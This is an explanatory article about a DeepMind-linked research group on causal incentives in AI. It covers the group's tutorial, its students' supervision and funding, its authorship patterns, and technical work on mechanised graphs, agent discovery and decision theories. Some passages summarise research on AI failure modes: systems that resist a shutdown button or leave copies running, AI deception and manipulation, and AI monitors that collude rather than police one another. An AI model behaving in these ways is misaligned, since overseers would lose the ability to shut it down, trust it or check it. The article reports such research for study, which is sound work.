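The answer depends on whether the assistant learns of the change before it settles on a policy. If it does, it can choose a new policy that takes advantage of a helper that never objects; otherwise it carries on as before. A mechanised graph can represent both cases because it has separate nodes for the helper's decision and the policy behind it. Intervening on the policy represents the case where the assistant learns of the change first, and intervening on the decision represents the case where it doesn't.

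Everitt's part on generalisation included a result that he and Richens had not yet published. They proved that if an agent keeps making nearly optimal decisions after any of a broad class of changes to how its environment works, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from those decisions alone. If the decisions are perfectly optimal, the model is exact. Such an agent must therefore have learned a causal model.

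The result assumes that the agent knows what has changed and does well after every change in the class, which few real systems would manage. The speakers used it to explain a known failure, in which a game-playing program trained with a coin always in the same place learns to go to that place and misses the coin when someone moves it. Because the coin never moves in training, the data cannot show whether the coin or the place causes the reward. The tutorial slides list the paper as forthcoming under another title, and by the following May it was the subject of Everitt's ICLR talk.

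The speakers concluded by sorting the group's topics into four steps: describing a real system as a causal model, working out how an agent in that model will behave, defining ethical ideas such as harm and deception in the same terms, and designing better objectives. This plan connected separate papers, most of which the group had written before drawing it up. The final slide invited the audience to "get involved" and gave the website's address.

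Some slides in Carey's and Fox's parts have a footer restricting them to DeepMind employees, while others are marked "Public". The speakers probably reused an internal template or slides from an earlier talk inside the company.

### The 2023 workshop

MacDermott also helped organize a workshop in October 2023 on agent foundations, the conceptual and mathematical study of what agents are and how to align them with human goals. There is no sign that the group was involved. On 30 November, he published *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, a dialogue with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Nora Ammann about how to strengthen the field. The dialogue mentions neither the workshop nor the group.

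In the dialogue, MacDermott, a member of the group, proposed a way to recruit established academics into AI safety. Programmes in the field usually pair a newcomer with an experienced safety researcher. In his version, a junior person who knows the safety literature would assist an established academic in, say, information theory, and the two would look for a connection between their fields. He thought organizers would have to approach such academics one by one, whereas the group's own open invitation relied on people coming to it.

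He also said he knew of no good introduction for academics that made a common-sense case for basic research on agency as a way to reduce the risks of AI. Five months earlier, he had signed the group's own introduction, which argues that understanding agents is key to those risks and was meant to be accessible to researchers from many backgrounds. He complained in part that existing material lacked the signs of legitimacy an academic needs to justify a project, and a series of forum posts would have had the same weakness.

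## Who supervised and paid the doctoral students?

All the doctoral students' supervisors named in the records are university academics. Everitt advised several students and wrote papers with them, but no thesis, university page or grant acknowledgement lists him as a supervisor or co-supervisor. Public research funders paid most of the students whose funding is known, and a private grant-maker paid for Carey's studies.

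A formal supervisor is the academic whom a university makes responsible for a doctoral student. A mentor guides the student's work without that appointment.

| Student | University | Formal supervisor | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Carey | Oxford | Robin Evans | Open Philanthropy |
| James Fox | Oxford | Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge | UK public money, through a doctoral training centre |
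| Lewis Hammond | Oxford | Not named, probably Abate or Wooldridge | UK public studentship |
| David Hyland | Oxford | Michael Wooldridge and Julian Gutierrez | Not known |
| Matt MacDermott | Imperial College London | Francesco Belardinelli | UK public money, through a doctoral training centre |
| Francis Rhys Ward | Imperial College London | Not named, probably Francesca Toni and Belardinelli | UK public money, through a doctoral training centre |
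| Eric Langlois | Toronto | David Duvenaud | Probably a Canadian public scholarship |

### Supervisors at the universities

Fox's case is the clearest. In his thesis, he thanked Abate and Wooldridge as his supervisors, and separately thanked Everitt for "exceptional mentorship" and "countless hours" of debate. Oxford's catalogue entry for the thesis lists two supervisors, both from the university's computer science department.

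Carey's only supervisor was the statistician Robin Evans. In his thesis, Carey thanked Evans for letting him work on all kinds of projects and for improving every one of them, so Evans evidently commented on papers he did not co-author. Everitt was more of a colleague. When Carey began his doctorate in 2020, he had already been an intern at OpenAI and, according to his CV, had led the AI safety team at FHI since 2019.

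MacDermott's profile at Imperial College London lists Belardinelli as his supervisor and mentions the group separately. Langlois named Duvenaud as his supervisor on *About Me*, his web page at the University of Toronto. He described his current work on how an AI system could learn its objective by interacting with a person, and listed his work with the group separately, under "other research". The University of Oxford's *David Hyland* page names Wooldridge and Gutierrez as his supervisors.

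The evidence about Ward is indirect. The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's profile *Francis Rhys Ward* quotes his praise for "my supervisors" without naming them, but his early papers suggest they were Toni and Belardinelli. The three wrote *A causal perspective on AI deception in games* (2022), which defined the incentives that one agent has to deceive another, and *Defining deception in structural causal games* (2023). Everitt became a co-author only on the next version, *Honesty is the best policy*, which added experiments with language models. The two earlier papers already used the group's concepts, so the group influenced Ward's work before Everitt became a co-author.

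The University of Oxford's *Lewis Hammond* page lists posts at three organisations, including an FHI affiliation for doctoral students, but no supervisor. Abate and Wooldridge, who wrote papers with him, are the most likely supervisors. But Everitt also co-wrote those papers, so the bylines alone don't show who was a supervisor and who was a mentor.

### What a mentor could and could not do

According to the University of Cambridge computer science department's list of research students, a supervisor is the student's main contact and collaborator, and the university officially appoints them. A second academic, the adviser, has a less formal role and mainly reviews the student's annual progress reports. Cambridge warns that other universities may use these words differently, but the difference in authority also applies at Oxford and Imperial, because the university that awards a degree decides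 whether the student is making enough progress.

Everitt could suggest a problem, criticize a proof or stop working on a paper, but he could not fail Fox at a progress review or end his doctorate. The university could do both, and it was also accountable to the public funder for the money. Neither Everitt nor the supervisors had the final say on the thesis. Its examiners were Kobi Gal and Giuseppe De Giacomo, who had not co-written any of the papers in it.

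Under this arrangement, Fox would have kept his supervisors, his doctoral place and his income if DeepMind had moved Everitt to other work. But he had no formal right to Everitt's time, and nobody would have been obliged to find him another mentor.

Formal joint supervision was not an unusual idea at Oxford, and the centre that funded Fox now advertises it. The University of Oxford's *Industry Studentships* page describes a project that a policy supervisor from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative will jointly supervise. Another Oxford notice, *Joint with LIGHTSPEED and the EPSRC CDT in Autonomous Intelligent Machines*, offers a four-year place linked to a company and names two supervisors, both Oxford academics. These notices appeared several years after Fox's admission, so they are only a rough guide to what the centre would have done in his case.

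An outside mentor could still strongly influence what students worked on, partly because their supervisors gave them freedom. Ward and Carey both praised their supervisors for this. Fox's centre also let students choose a project late. According to UKRI's *Autonomous Intelligent Machines & Systems* record for one of the centre's students, the research topic, and even the department, would be settled only at the end of the first year.

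Some students may have encountered the subject before they had to choose. Carey's CV lists a 2019 lecture and tutorial on "Incentives and AI Safety" at an unnamed Oxford doctoral training centre. Fox, whose doctorate began during the pandemic, appears in the acknowledgements of Everitt's 2019 preprint, so the two probably knew each other before Oxford appointed Fox's supervisors.

### Grants and scholarships

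UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most of the British government's research money, paid at least four of the students. One of its councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), supported the two at Oxford. In the acknowledgements of *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), Hammond credited a studentship from an EPSRC doctoral training partnership, under which the council funds doctoral places and the university chooses the students. Fox credited EPSRC's doctoral training centre in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems, which admits students in yearly cohorts and gives them shared courses as well as money.

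Ward and MacDermott belonged to a different centre, for Safe and Trusted AI. They credited its UKRI grant in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a paper on what it means for an AI system to intend something. Researchers from King's College London and Imperial train the centre's students, according to its notice *Deceptive AI & Society*. In a profile for the centre, MacDermott said he joined because a cohort offers more community than a traditional doctorate, and because this one was in his field, which would bring collaborators and mentors.

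The centre and the group therefore offered some of the same things. In the paper on intention, Ward and colleagues thanked Carey, Fox, Hammond and Damiano Fornasiere, group members who were not authors, for feedback and help. They also thanked the members of "the Causal Incentives, CLArg, and ICL AGI Safety Reading groups". This may mean that the Causal Incentives Working Group read papers together, though "Reading" may apply only to the last group named. The students got advice from one another as well as from Everitt.

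In his thesis, Carey thanked Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that supports work on risks from AI, for funding that "made my studies possible". He also kept his FHI post for about the first two years of his doctorate, so the university employed him while he studied there.

Everitt and colleagues wrote that a Leverhulme Trust grant for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence supported the AAAI paper. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), which Carey later extended for his thesis, acknowledges the same grant and an award from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. It does not name the holder of the Canadian award, but Langlois was the only author at a Canadian university, and the reference number begins with the code for the council's doctoral scholarships.

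### Internships at DeepMind

DeepMind contributed the time of Everitt and its other researchers, but none of the students credited it with paying their fees or living costs. It did employ Carey as an intern from July to October 2022. He and Everitt published *Human Control*, a paper on shutting AI systems down safely, in 2023. They may have started it during the internship, though Carey's CV does not connect the two.

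Langlois probably had a placement too, because he listed DeepMind among his affiliations on the January 2020 preprint. His web page mentions only an earlier residency at Google Brain, a Google research team that was then separate from DeepMind.

There is no sign that the other students interned at DeepMind. Fox does not thank anyone for an internship there in his thesis. Ward spent a summer during his doctorate at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, studying the incentives that AI agents may have to manipulate people and one another. His profile at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, lists six earlier workplaces, none of them DeepMind. The membership slide that Carey and colleagues showed in July 2023 lists every student under a university. Short profiles leave things out, so a brief placement could have gone unrecorded.

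### What went into two of the theses

Carey and Fox both built their theses largely from co-authored papers. The table lists their co-authors for each part. In his introduction, Carey matched each chapter to a paper. Fox only listed his papers, so the table matches them to chapters by subject.

| Thesis | Chapter | Subject | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | 3 | Incentives of a single decision-maker | Langlois, van Merwijk, Legg, Everitt |
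| Carey | 4 | Shutting an AI system down safely | Everitt |
| Carey | 5 | Which observations matter to a forgetful agent | Sanghack Lee, Evans |
| Fox | 3 and 6 | Causality in games | Hammond, Everitt, Carey, Abate, Wooldridge |
| Fox | 4 | Ruling out implausible outcomes of games | Hammond, Everitt, Abate, Wooldridge |
| Fox | 5 | Players who forget | MacDermott, Paul Harrenstein, Abate, Wooldridge |
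| Fox | 6, in part | Kinds of intervention in games | Manuj Mishra, Wooldridge |
| Fox | Appendix | Software for influence diagrams | Everitt, Carey, Langlois, Abate, Wooldridge |

Carey's third chapter is a longer version of the AAAI paper, prepared for a journal. It adds the impact incentive, which covers side effects, and sections on intent and on agents that make several decisions. The fourth chapter is the *Human Control* paper, in which Carey and Everitt describe several ways a shutdown button can fail: the system may ignore the instruction, influence whether the person gives it, or leave copies of itself running afterwards. They then set out the conditions of obedience, vigilance and caution that Carey taught at the 2023 tutorial, and examine which algorithms can meet them.

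The fifth chapter is the only one Carey wrote with his formal supervisor and the only one he wrote without Everitt. It is about "material" observations, meaning those whose removal would lower the best expected utility an agent can reach. Earlier tests for these observations worked well when a diagram was "soluble", which means that anything the agent forgets between decisions is irrelevant to finding the best policy.

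Otherwise, it may be impossible to solve an agent's decisions one at a time. Suppose an agent sees a coin, writes 0 or 1 on a note and forgets everything. Later it reads the note and earns a utility of 1 if it calls the coin correctly. The best way to write the note depends on how the agent will read it, and vice versa. Seeing the coin is material, because without it the expected utility falls from 1 to 0.5.

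Carey, Lee and Evans proved that observations can be material in a class of such diagrams where the strongest earlier test had left the question open, but they did not find a complete test. Their chapter followed on from a 2022 paper in which van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt gave a complete test for soluble diagrams. Carey's supervisor therefore helped him extend work he had begun with Everitt, his collaborator at DeepMind.

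In the chapters around these papers, Carey placed the group's models among older ones and discussed their weaknesses. One weakness is that some counterfactual claims can't be tested by experiment, even in principle. In a variant of his sprinkler example, grass is healthy 90% of the time with the sprinkler on and 10% of the time with it off. This could be because 90% of lawns need water and the other 10% thrive only when dry, or because 80% need water, 10% are always healthy and 10% never are. Turning sprinklers on and off gives the same results in both cases. But if the sprinkler is on half of the time and someone finds a healthy lawn, the probability that it would be healthy with the sprinkler on is 90% in the first case and 100% in the second. Carey acknowledged that he could not always avoid relying on counterfactuals that combine two such imagined worlds. The thesis contains no experiments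 on AI systems.

Fox's formal supervisors had a larger part in his papers than Evans had in Carey's. Wooldridge co-wrote all five papers behind the thesis, Abate four and Everitt three. Fox also acknowledged Hammond as an equal first author of much of the work. Fox and MacDermott, members of the group at different universities, co-wrote the paper on players who forget. It has no co-author from DeepMind, but the group lists it on its website.

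Fox says most of his thesis comes from these papers. The thesis adds a scheme that connects them. He arranged the models by the number of agents (none, one or many) and by the kind of causal question they can answer, so that results proved for a simpler model carry over to the more general ones. He left out three other papers from his doctorate because they did not fit the narrative, including *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which he wrote with MacDermott, Belardinelli and Everitt.

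## How was authorship shared?

Tom Everitt co-wrote 18 of the 20 works on the group's website, and Ryan Carey co-wrote eight, the second most. The order of names, the marks for equal contribution and the two works without Everitt suggest that the group was more than one researcher and his co-authors.

### Counting the list

The figures come from a copy of the Causal Incentives Working Group's website stored on 4 April 2025. Each entry in its list of papers counts as one work, whether it is a journal article, a workshop paper or a preprint, and each named author gets one credit for it. This gives 20 works, 26 authors and 81 credits. The count excludes blog posts and software but includes a paper describing the software and the two early preprints that the 2021 AAAI paper replaced. Without those preprints there are 18 works, of which Everitt co-wrote 16 and Carey seven.

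The table shows everyone with at least three works. Of the other 14 authors, five have two works and nine have one.

| Author | Institution | Works | Times first author | Times last author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Everitt | DeepMind | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Ryan Carey | Oxford | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Alessandro Abate | Oxford | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| James Fox | Oxford | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Eric Langlois | Toronto | 4 | 1 | 0 |
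| Shane Legg | DeepMind | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Matt MacDermott | Imperial | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Michael Wooldridge | Oxford | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Francesco Belardinelli | Imperial | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Lewis Hammond | Oxford | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ramana Kumar | DeepMind | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Jon Richens | DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 0 |

DeepMind researchers appear on 19 of the works, Oxford authors on ten, Imperial authors on five and Toronto's Langlois on four. Fourteen works have authors from both DeepMind and at least one of the three universities.

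Everitt's name is on 90% of the listed works, but they have four authors on average, so that figure doesn't measure his share of the research. Dividing the credit for each work equally among its authors gives Everitt 5.1 of the 20 works, Carey 2.2 and Langlois 1.1. This is crude, since some authors surely did much more than others, but it gives a better sense of scale than counting the works each person is named on.

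### The order of names

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who guided it. Some other fields list authors alphabetically. Only two of the 20 works have their authors in alphabetical order, and one of those has just two authors, so the order probably gives some information about each author's role.

Doctoral students are first authors of at least nine works. In five of these, Everitt is listed after the leading student or students, and the university supervisors are listed last. The simplest case is a paper on decision theories by MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, in that order. The others are Ward's paper on deception, two papers led by Hammond and Fox on games, and Fox's paper on the software.

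The other four papers do not follow this order. Ward's paper on intention lists Everitt last, after the Imperial academics. Fox's paper on players who forget does not list Everitt. Carey and Langlois each wrote a paper with Everitt as the only co-author.

Every paper on the list led by Fox, Hammond, MacDermott or Ward names as a co-author at least one academic who supervised them, or probably did. Robin Evans, who supervised Carey, and David Duvenaud, who supervised Langlois, appear on none of the listed papers. The students' universities and supervisors therefore shaped the author lists, as did Everitt. The lists don't show whether Abate and Wooldridge worked on every one of their students' papers or their research group had a looser rule about who counts as an author.

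At least three works have only DeepMind authors. Everitt is first author and Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, is last on two from 2019. Richens is first and Everitt last on the third, from 2024. *Discovering Agents* (2023), the paper on how to recognize an agent, has five DeepMind authors and one Imperial student, MacDermott, who is listed fifth. His supervisor is not an author. He seems to have joined a project that DeepMind researchers were already leading.

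Everitt is on all eight works dated up to 2021 and is the first author of four. He is on ten of the twelve works from 2022 onwards, last on seven and first on none. Most likely, he moved from leading papers to guiding other people's. The same shift appears between the 2020 preprint, which lists him third of four authors, and its revised version, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, which lists him last, after Carey, Langlois, Chris van Merwijk and Legg.

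### Equal contribution

An equal-contribution mark tells readers to ignore the order of certain names. The group's website has such marks on three works:

| Work | Authors with the mark | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 preprint | Carey, Langlois | Everitt, Legg |
| AAAI paper, 2021 | Everitt, Carey, Langlois | Pedro Ortega, Legg |
| Paper on value of information, 2022 | van Merwijk, Carey | Everitt |

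The AAAI paper by Everitt and colleagues merged two preprints, one led by Everitt and the other by Carey and Langlois. It lists all three as equal contributors, which looks like a fair way to credit both projects but does not show who wrote which proofs.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) is by van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt. Van Merwijk and Carey are marked as equal authors. Both gave Oxford addresses, van Merwijk's in philosophy, and no university supervisor was a co-author. Without the equal-authorship mark, Carey would look like the second author on both this paper and the AAAI paper.

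The claim that Hammond and Fox contributed equally comes from Fox, whose thesis marks them as equal first authors on *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) and on their 2021 paper on games. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, the asterisks beside their names mark them only as corresponding authors, and the website doesn't mark them as equal contributors either.

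Fox benefits from that claim, because Hammond's name comes first on both papers. But the claim is probably accurate, because Fox's thesis supervisors co-wrote both papers and would have known if it was wrong. Fox's poster for *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, the 2021 paper, lists him before Hammond. This is weak evidence, since he was presenting the poster, and its asterisks only mark the Oxford authors.

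Counting equal first authors as leaders changes the ranking and makes Everitt one of several people who led research. Everitt and Carey each led or co-led four works, as did Fox if his thesis is accurate, and Langlois led or co-led three.

### The two works without Everitt

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023), the paper on players who forget, is the only listed work with no DeepMind author. Three of its authors, Fox, Hammond and MacDermott, were doctoral students. The other three were Abate, Wooldridge and Paul Harrenstein, a researcher in Fox's group at Oxford. MacDermott's supervisor is not an author, so MacDermott took part as a collaborator of the Oxford students. The paper won the best paper award at a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge.

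This is good evidence that students worked together directly, across universities, without Everitt as a co-author. But they did not work apart from the group. Fox and colleagues thanked Carey, Everitt and Ward for feedback, and they cited at least eight other papers from the group's list. (In the publication list of his thesis, Fox left Hammond out of the authors. This is probably a slip, since Hammond's name is on the paper itself and on the website.)

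The other work, *Counterfactual harm* (2022), is by Richens, Beard and Thompson, none of whom is among the group's known students. Richens worked at DeepMind, Rory Beard at a company called Comind, and Daniel Thompson at Babylon, a digital health company. They defined the harm an action does to a person by comparing what happened with what would have happened under some default action, and applied the definition to drug doses.

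The medical example suggests that the project grew out of Richens's earlier work, since he had co-written a 2020 paper on using causal models for medical diagnosis. The paper is probably on the list because Richens was a member by 2023 and it uses causal models to make AI systems safer. It is less closely connected to the group's other work than Fox's paper is, though Richens and his colleagues cited at least three papers from the list and thanked Everitt and Carey for discussions and comments. They also thanked several people outside the group, including the computer scientist Joseph Halpern.

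Two works are too few to generalise much from. Students collaborated directly on one, and the other is a member's research with outsiders, which the website also included.

### One centre or several?

Everitt was arguably the collaboration's single centre. He co-wrote 18 of the 20 works and, according to their acknowledgements, commented on the other two. Carey had a part in at least ten, but co-wrote none on the list without Everitt. The two works Everitt did not co-write have nine authors between them and none in common. Everitt wrote at least one paper with 22 of the other 25 authors, compared with 13 for MacDermott and 12 for Carey.

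A different test gives the opposite result. Removing Everitt's name from the papers leaves 25 authors, who still form a single network when two people are connected if they share a paper. Carey connects the Oxford students to Langlois, Legg and the people who wrote the 2022 papers. MacDermott connects the Oxford students to Ward and the Imperial academics, and to Richens and Kumar at DeepMind. Removing Carey as well cuts off only three authors from the rest.

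The two tests differ because the second assumes that the papers would have existed without Everitt, which is doubtful for many of them. It does show that his co-authors also worked with one another. Everitt led none of the papers after 2021, and the 20 works have twelve different first authors.

Some of these connections also predated the group. Carey's CV lists a 2018 report written with a Z. Kenton, almost certainly the Zachary Kenton who later led *Discovering Agents*. Everitt was not a co-author.

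The website probably also overstates Everitt's share, because it leaves out several related papers. Its newest entries are from conferences in May 2024, so it seems not to have been updated for most of a year. One missing paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), does list Everitt as an author, according to ML Anthology, a database of machine learning papers.

Other missing papers were written without him. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024), by Carey, Lee and Evans, is the basis for the fifth chapter of Carey's thesis. Manuj Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge's 2024 paper on interventions in games is also missing. So are Ward's two early papers on deception with his Imperial co-authors, perhaps because the website lists their successor.

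Adding these five papers brings the total to 25 works. Everitt is an author on 19, so his share falls from 90% to 76%. The longer list is also incomplete, but it shows that the first figure depends partly on which papers someone chose to put on the website and when they stopped adding them.

Everitt seems to have been at the centre of the working group, with smaller groups forming around him. Fox, Hammond, Abate and Wooldridge worked on games at Oxford, and Ward, MacDermott, Belardinelli and Francesca Toni formed another group at Imperial. By 2023, members of these smaller groups had written papers without Everitt. Carey, also a founder, had a wide range of co-authors, but Everitt co-authored all of his listed work.

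Author lists do not show who proposed a problem. In 2019, Everitt and two colleagues promised a paper on diagrams with several agents, before Hammond and Fox published theirs, so the idea may have come from DeepMind. It may equally have come from Wooldridge, who had long worked on systems with many agents. Ward had written about deception before Everitt became his co-author, which suggests that the student proposed that problem.

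Acknowledgements name some of the people who read drafts. In their paper on games, Hammond and colleagues thanked people who were not authors, including Kenton, Richens, van Merwijk and Harrenstein. Readers at DeepMind and Oxford could therefore help with a paper without being listed as authors. Without statements of who did what, it is impossible to tell how much more an author in the middle of a list contributed than one of these readers.

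Nor do the lists include projects that failed, or people who wrote to Everitt and never became co-authors.

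## How did shared definitions and software connect separate projects?

The group's members could use one another's results because they described different problems in the same terms. Ryan Carey wrote in an online comment that a major goal of the group was to analyze different problems with consistent definitions and a shared framework. He cited as an example a paper for the 2022 AAAI conference about pursuing an objective without using unwanted means. He expected the paper to bring order to a handful of existing papers on AI safety.

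Members developed the mechanised graph to study games, then reused the definition in other projects to recognize agents and to compare theories of rational choice. They did not use it when they wanted a numerical measure of how goal-directed a system is.

### Giving each rule its own node

An ordinary causal graph has one node for each variable and doesn't show the rules that set the variables' values. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable to represent its rule. For a decision, this is the decision rule, which specifies what the agent does in each situation it might see. For any other variable, the rule gives the probability of each value given the variable's direct causes. An arrow runs from each rule to its variable.

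Arrows can also run from one rule to another. Causal modellers usually assume that changing one rule in a system doesn't affect the others. This assumption fails when the system contains agents, because an agent chooses its decision rule in response to its situation. For example, a firm that learns its applicants have become lazier may hire fewer of them.

In *Reasoning about causality in games*, Hammond and colleagues used these arrows to show what each agent's choice depends on. In his thesis, Fox defines a rule as relevant to a decision if changing that rule alone can change the set of decision rules a rational agent might choose. When every agent plays its best response to the others, the arrows between the ordinary variables are enough to work out which rules can be relevant.

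The idea came from earlier work. In 2002, Philip Dawid had given rules their own nodes in a graph. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, who developed influence diagrams for several agents, had drawn graphs showing which decision rules depend on which others, mainly to solve games faster. Hammond and colleagues added questions about the effects of intervening in a game.

### Forcing a worker to study

Fox illustrates such questions with a game adapted from the economist Michael Spence. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability. The worker knows which and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then sees the worker's education but not their temperament.

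A job is worth 5 to the worker. Studying lowers a hard-working person's payoff by 1 and a lazy person's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working person, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. Rejecting a lazy person doesn't change the firm's payoff.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Fox finds three kinds in this game:

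| Who studies | Whom the firm hires | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree, and graduates with any probability | 5 |
| Half of the hard-working people | All graduates, and others with probability 80% | 4 |
| Everybody | All graduates, and others with probability 60% or less | 3.5 |

When nobody studies, the firm earns an average of 0.5 by hiring and loses 0.5 by rejecting, so it hires. It never meets a graduate, so the equilibrium doesn't determine how it would treat one. When everybody studies, a lazy graduate gets 3. Skipping university would be worth 5 times the probability that the firm hires someone without a degree, so that probability cannot exceed 60%.

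Suppose someone forces the worker to study without telling the firm, which keeps its existing policy. Studying lowers the worker's payoff by 1.5 on average. If the firm hires graduates, the worker ends up with 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. But in the equilibrium where nobody studies, the firm may reject graduates, which leaves the worker with −1.5. Fox lists −1.5 and 3.5 as the possible answers. The values in between are also possible, because that equilibrium allows the firm to hire graduates with any probability.

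If the firm knows that the worker had no choice, it no longer treats a degree as evidence of temperament. It compares a gain of 0.5 from hiring with a loss of 0.5 from rejecting, and hires. The worker gets 3.5 whichever equilibrium they would otherwise have played, which is never better for them than being left alone. The firm avoids the loss it would have made by rejecting graduates.

As with the AI helper in the 2023 tutorial, the two cases are interventions on different nodes of the mechanised graph. Fixing the worker's decision rule also changes the firm's rule, through the arrow that connects them, but fixing only the decision does not. Hammond and colleagues treat the first as an intervention made before agents choose their policies and the second as one made after.

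The same model answers other questions about the worker:

| Situation | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| An observer learns that the worker chose to study | 4 or 3.5 |
| Someone forces the worker to study, and the firm does not know | Between −1.5 and 3.5 |
| Someone forces the worker to study, and the firm knows | 3.5 |
| A lottery sends the worker to university half of the time, and the firm knows | 4.25 |

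An observer who sees the worker study can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody studies. If only some hard-working people study, anyone who studies must be hard-working and gets 4. Under the lottery, the firm hires everyone and the worker studies only half of the time, losing an average of 1.5 when they do.

When a game has several equilibria, a question about it can have several answers, so Hammond and colleagues ask, for example, whether an intervention would raise an agent's payoff in every equilibrium. Fox's thesis also covers cases where each agent knows about different changes. The worker might have another job offer that the firm does not know about, while the firm has a hiring quota unknown to the worker. The method is to apply the changes that some agents can see, let those agents choose and fix their policies, and then apply the next changes.

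### Recognizing an agent

The group's tests for incentives begin with a diagram in which someone has already marked the decisions and utilities. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) asked how to justify those marks. They used the definition of mechanised games from a paper by Hammond and colleagues, which they cited as "forthcoming" because the journal had not yet published it.

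The group proposed that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would usually change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse standing in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so 25% of the time the mouse slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and going left gets it with probability 30%.

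If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left and lets the mouse learn this over many trials, the mouse will start going left. Its choice also changes if the ice is made so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side. The mouse's decision rule therefore responds to the rules for both the cheese and the ice.

These responses alone do not show what the mouse wants. Kenton and colleagues used further experiments that cut the connections between variables:

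- If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its position was only a means to an end.
- If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, it stops adapting to the location of the cheese. Its adaptation had depended on what the choice could achieve.

The mouse's choice is therefore a decision and the cheese is its utility. Kenton and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm that takes the results of such experiments and returns a diagram with decisions and utilities marked. A second algorithm does the reverse, converting a marked diagram into a mechanised graph.

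They proved that the method gives the right diagram under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way. These conditions are much easier to meet in a software simulation than in an economy. Under weaker conditions, the method can still find decisions but may also mark other variables as decisions.

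Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where the experimenter draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat behaves as before and therefore does not count as an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does count. Kenton and colleagues reached the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it stays fixed after training.

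### Comparing theories of rational choice

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli applied the same graphs to an old dispute in philosophy. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box.

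Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Someone who takes one box can expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 for someone who takes both.

In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the person's decision rule to the predictor's rule. A causal decision theorist intervenes on the decision, which cuts its connection to the decision rule and therefore to the prediction. An evidential decision theorist treats the decision as an observation, so it remains evidence about the prediction. Functional decision theory, a more recent proposal, recommends choosing how every instance of one's decision procedure should behave. MacDermott and colleagues represented this as an intervention on the decision rule, which changes both the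 decision and the prediction.

This is the same kind of intervention as forcing the worker to study when the firm knows about it. In each case, changing an agent's rule also changes the behavior of others who anticipate that rule.

In a second version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the larger box if it expects the person to take only that box on seeing it full. Causal and evidential theorists both take the extra $1,000, so the predictor usually leaves the larger box empty, and the theorists expect to win $11,000. Someone who had committed beforehand to leaving the $1,000 when the other box is full would expect $990,010.

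A third problem involves two programs with identical source code. Each must cooperate or defect, and each does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

| Theory | How the agent calculates | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Intervenes on its decision, given what it sees | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Evidential | Treats its decision as evidence, given what it sees | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
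| Updateless causal | Intervenes on its decision rule, whatever it will see | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Does the same, but counts its twin's rule as an effect of its own | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The table separates two features of functional decision theory. Choosing a whole rule in advance explains its answer when the boxes are transparent. The theory also has an unusual view of causation, in which a program can influence its twin because both run the same code. This explains its answer for the identical programs.

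MacDermott and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knows how an agent would discover such logical effects by observation or experiment. They also pointed out a use in AI safety, where some proposals rely on AI systems to police one another, but systems that reason like the cooperating twins might collude instead. Earlier work on incentives had assumed causal decision theory. They hoped others could use mechanised graphs to repeat that work for agents that reason differently, though they did not do so themselves.

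### A measure without rule nodes

MacDermott also helped write *Discovering Agents*. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, he and his colleagues kept causal influence diagrams but dropped the rule nodes. They objected that the earlier method requires someone to label each variable by hand as a rule or an ordinary variable, and that it gives only a yes or no answer.

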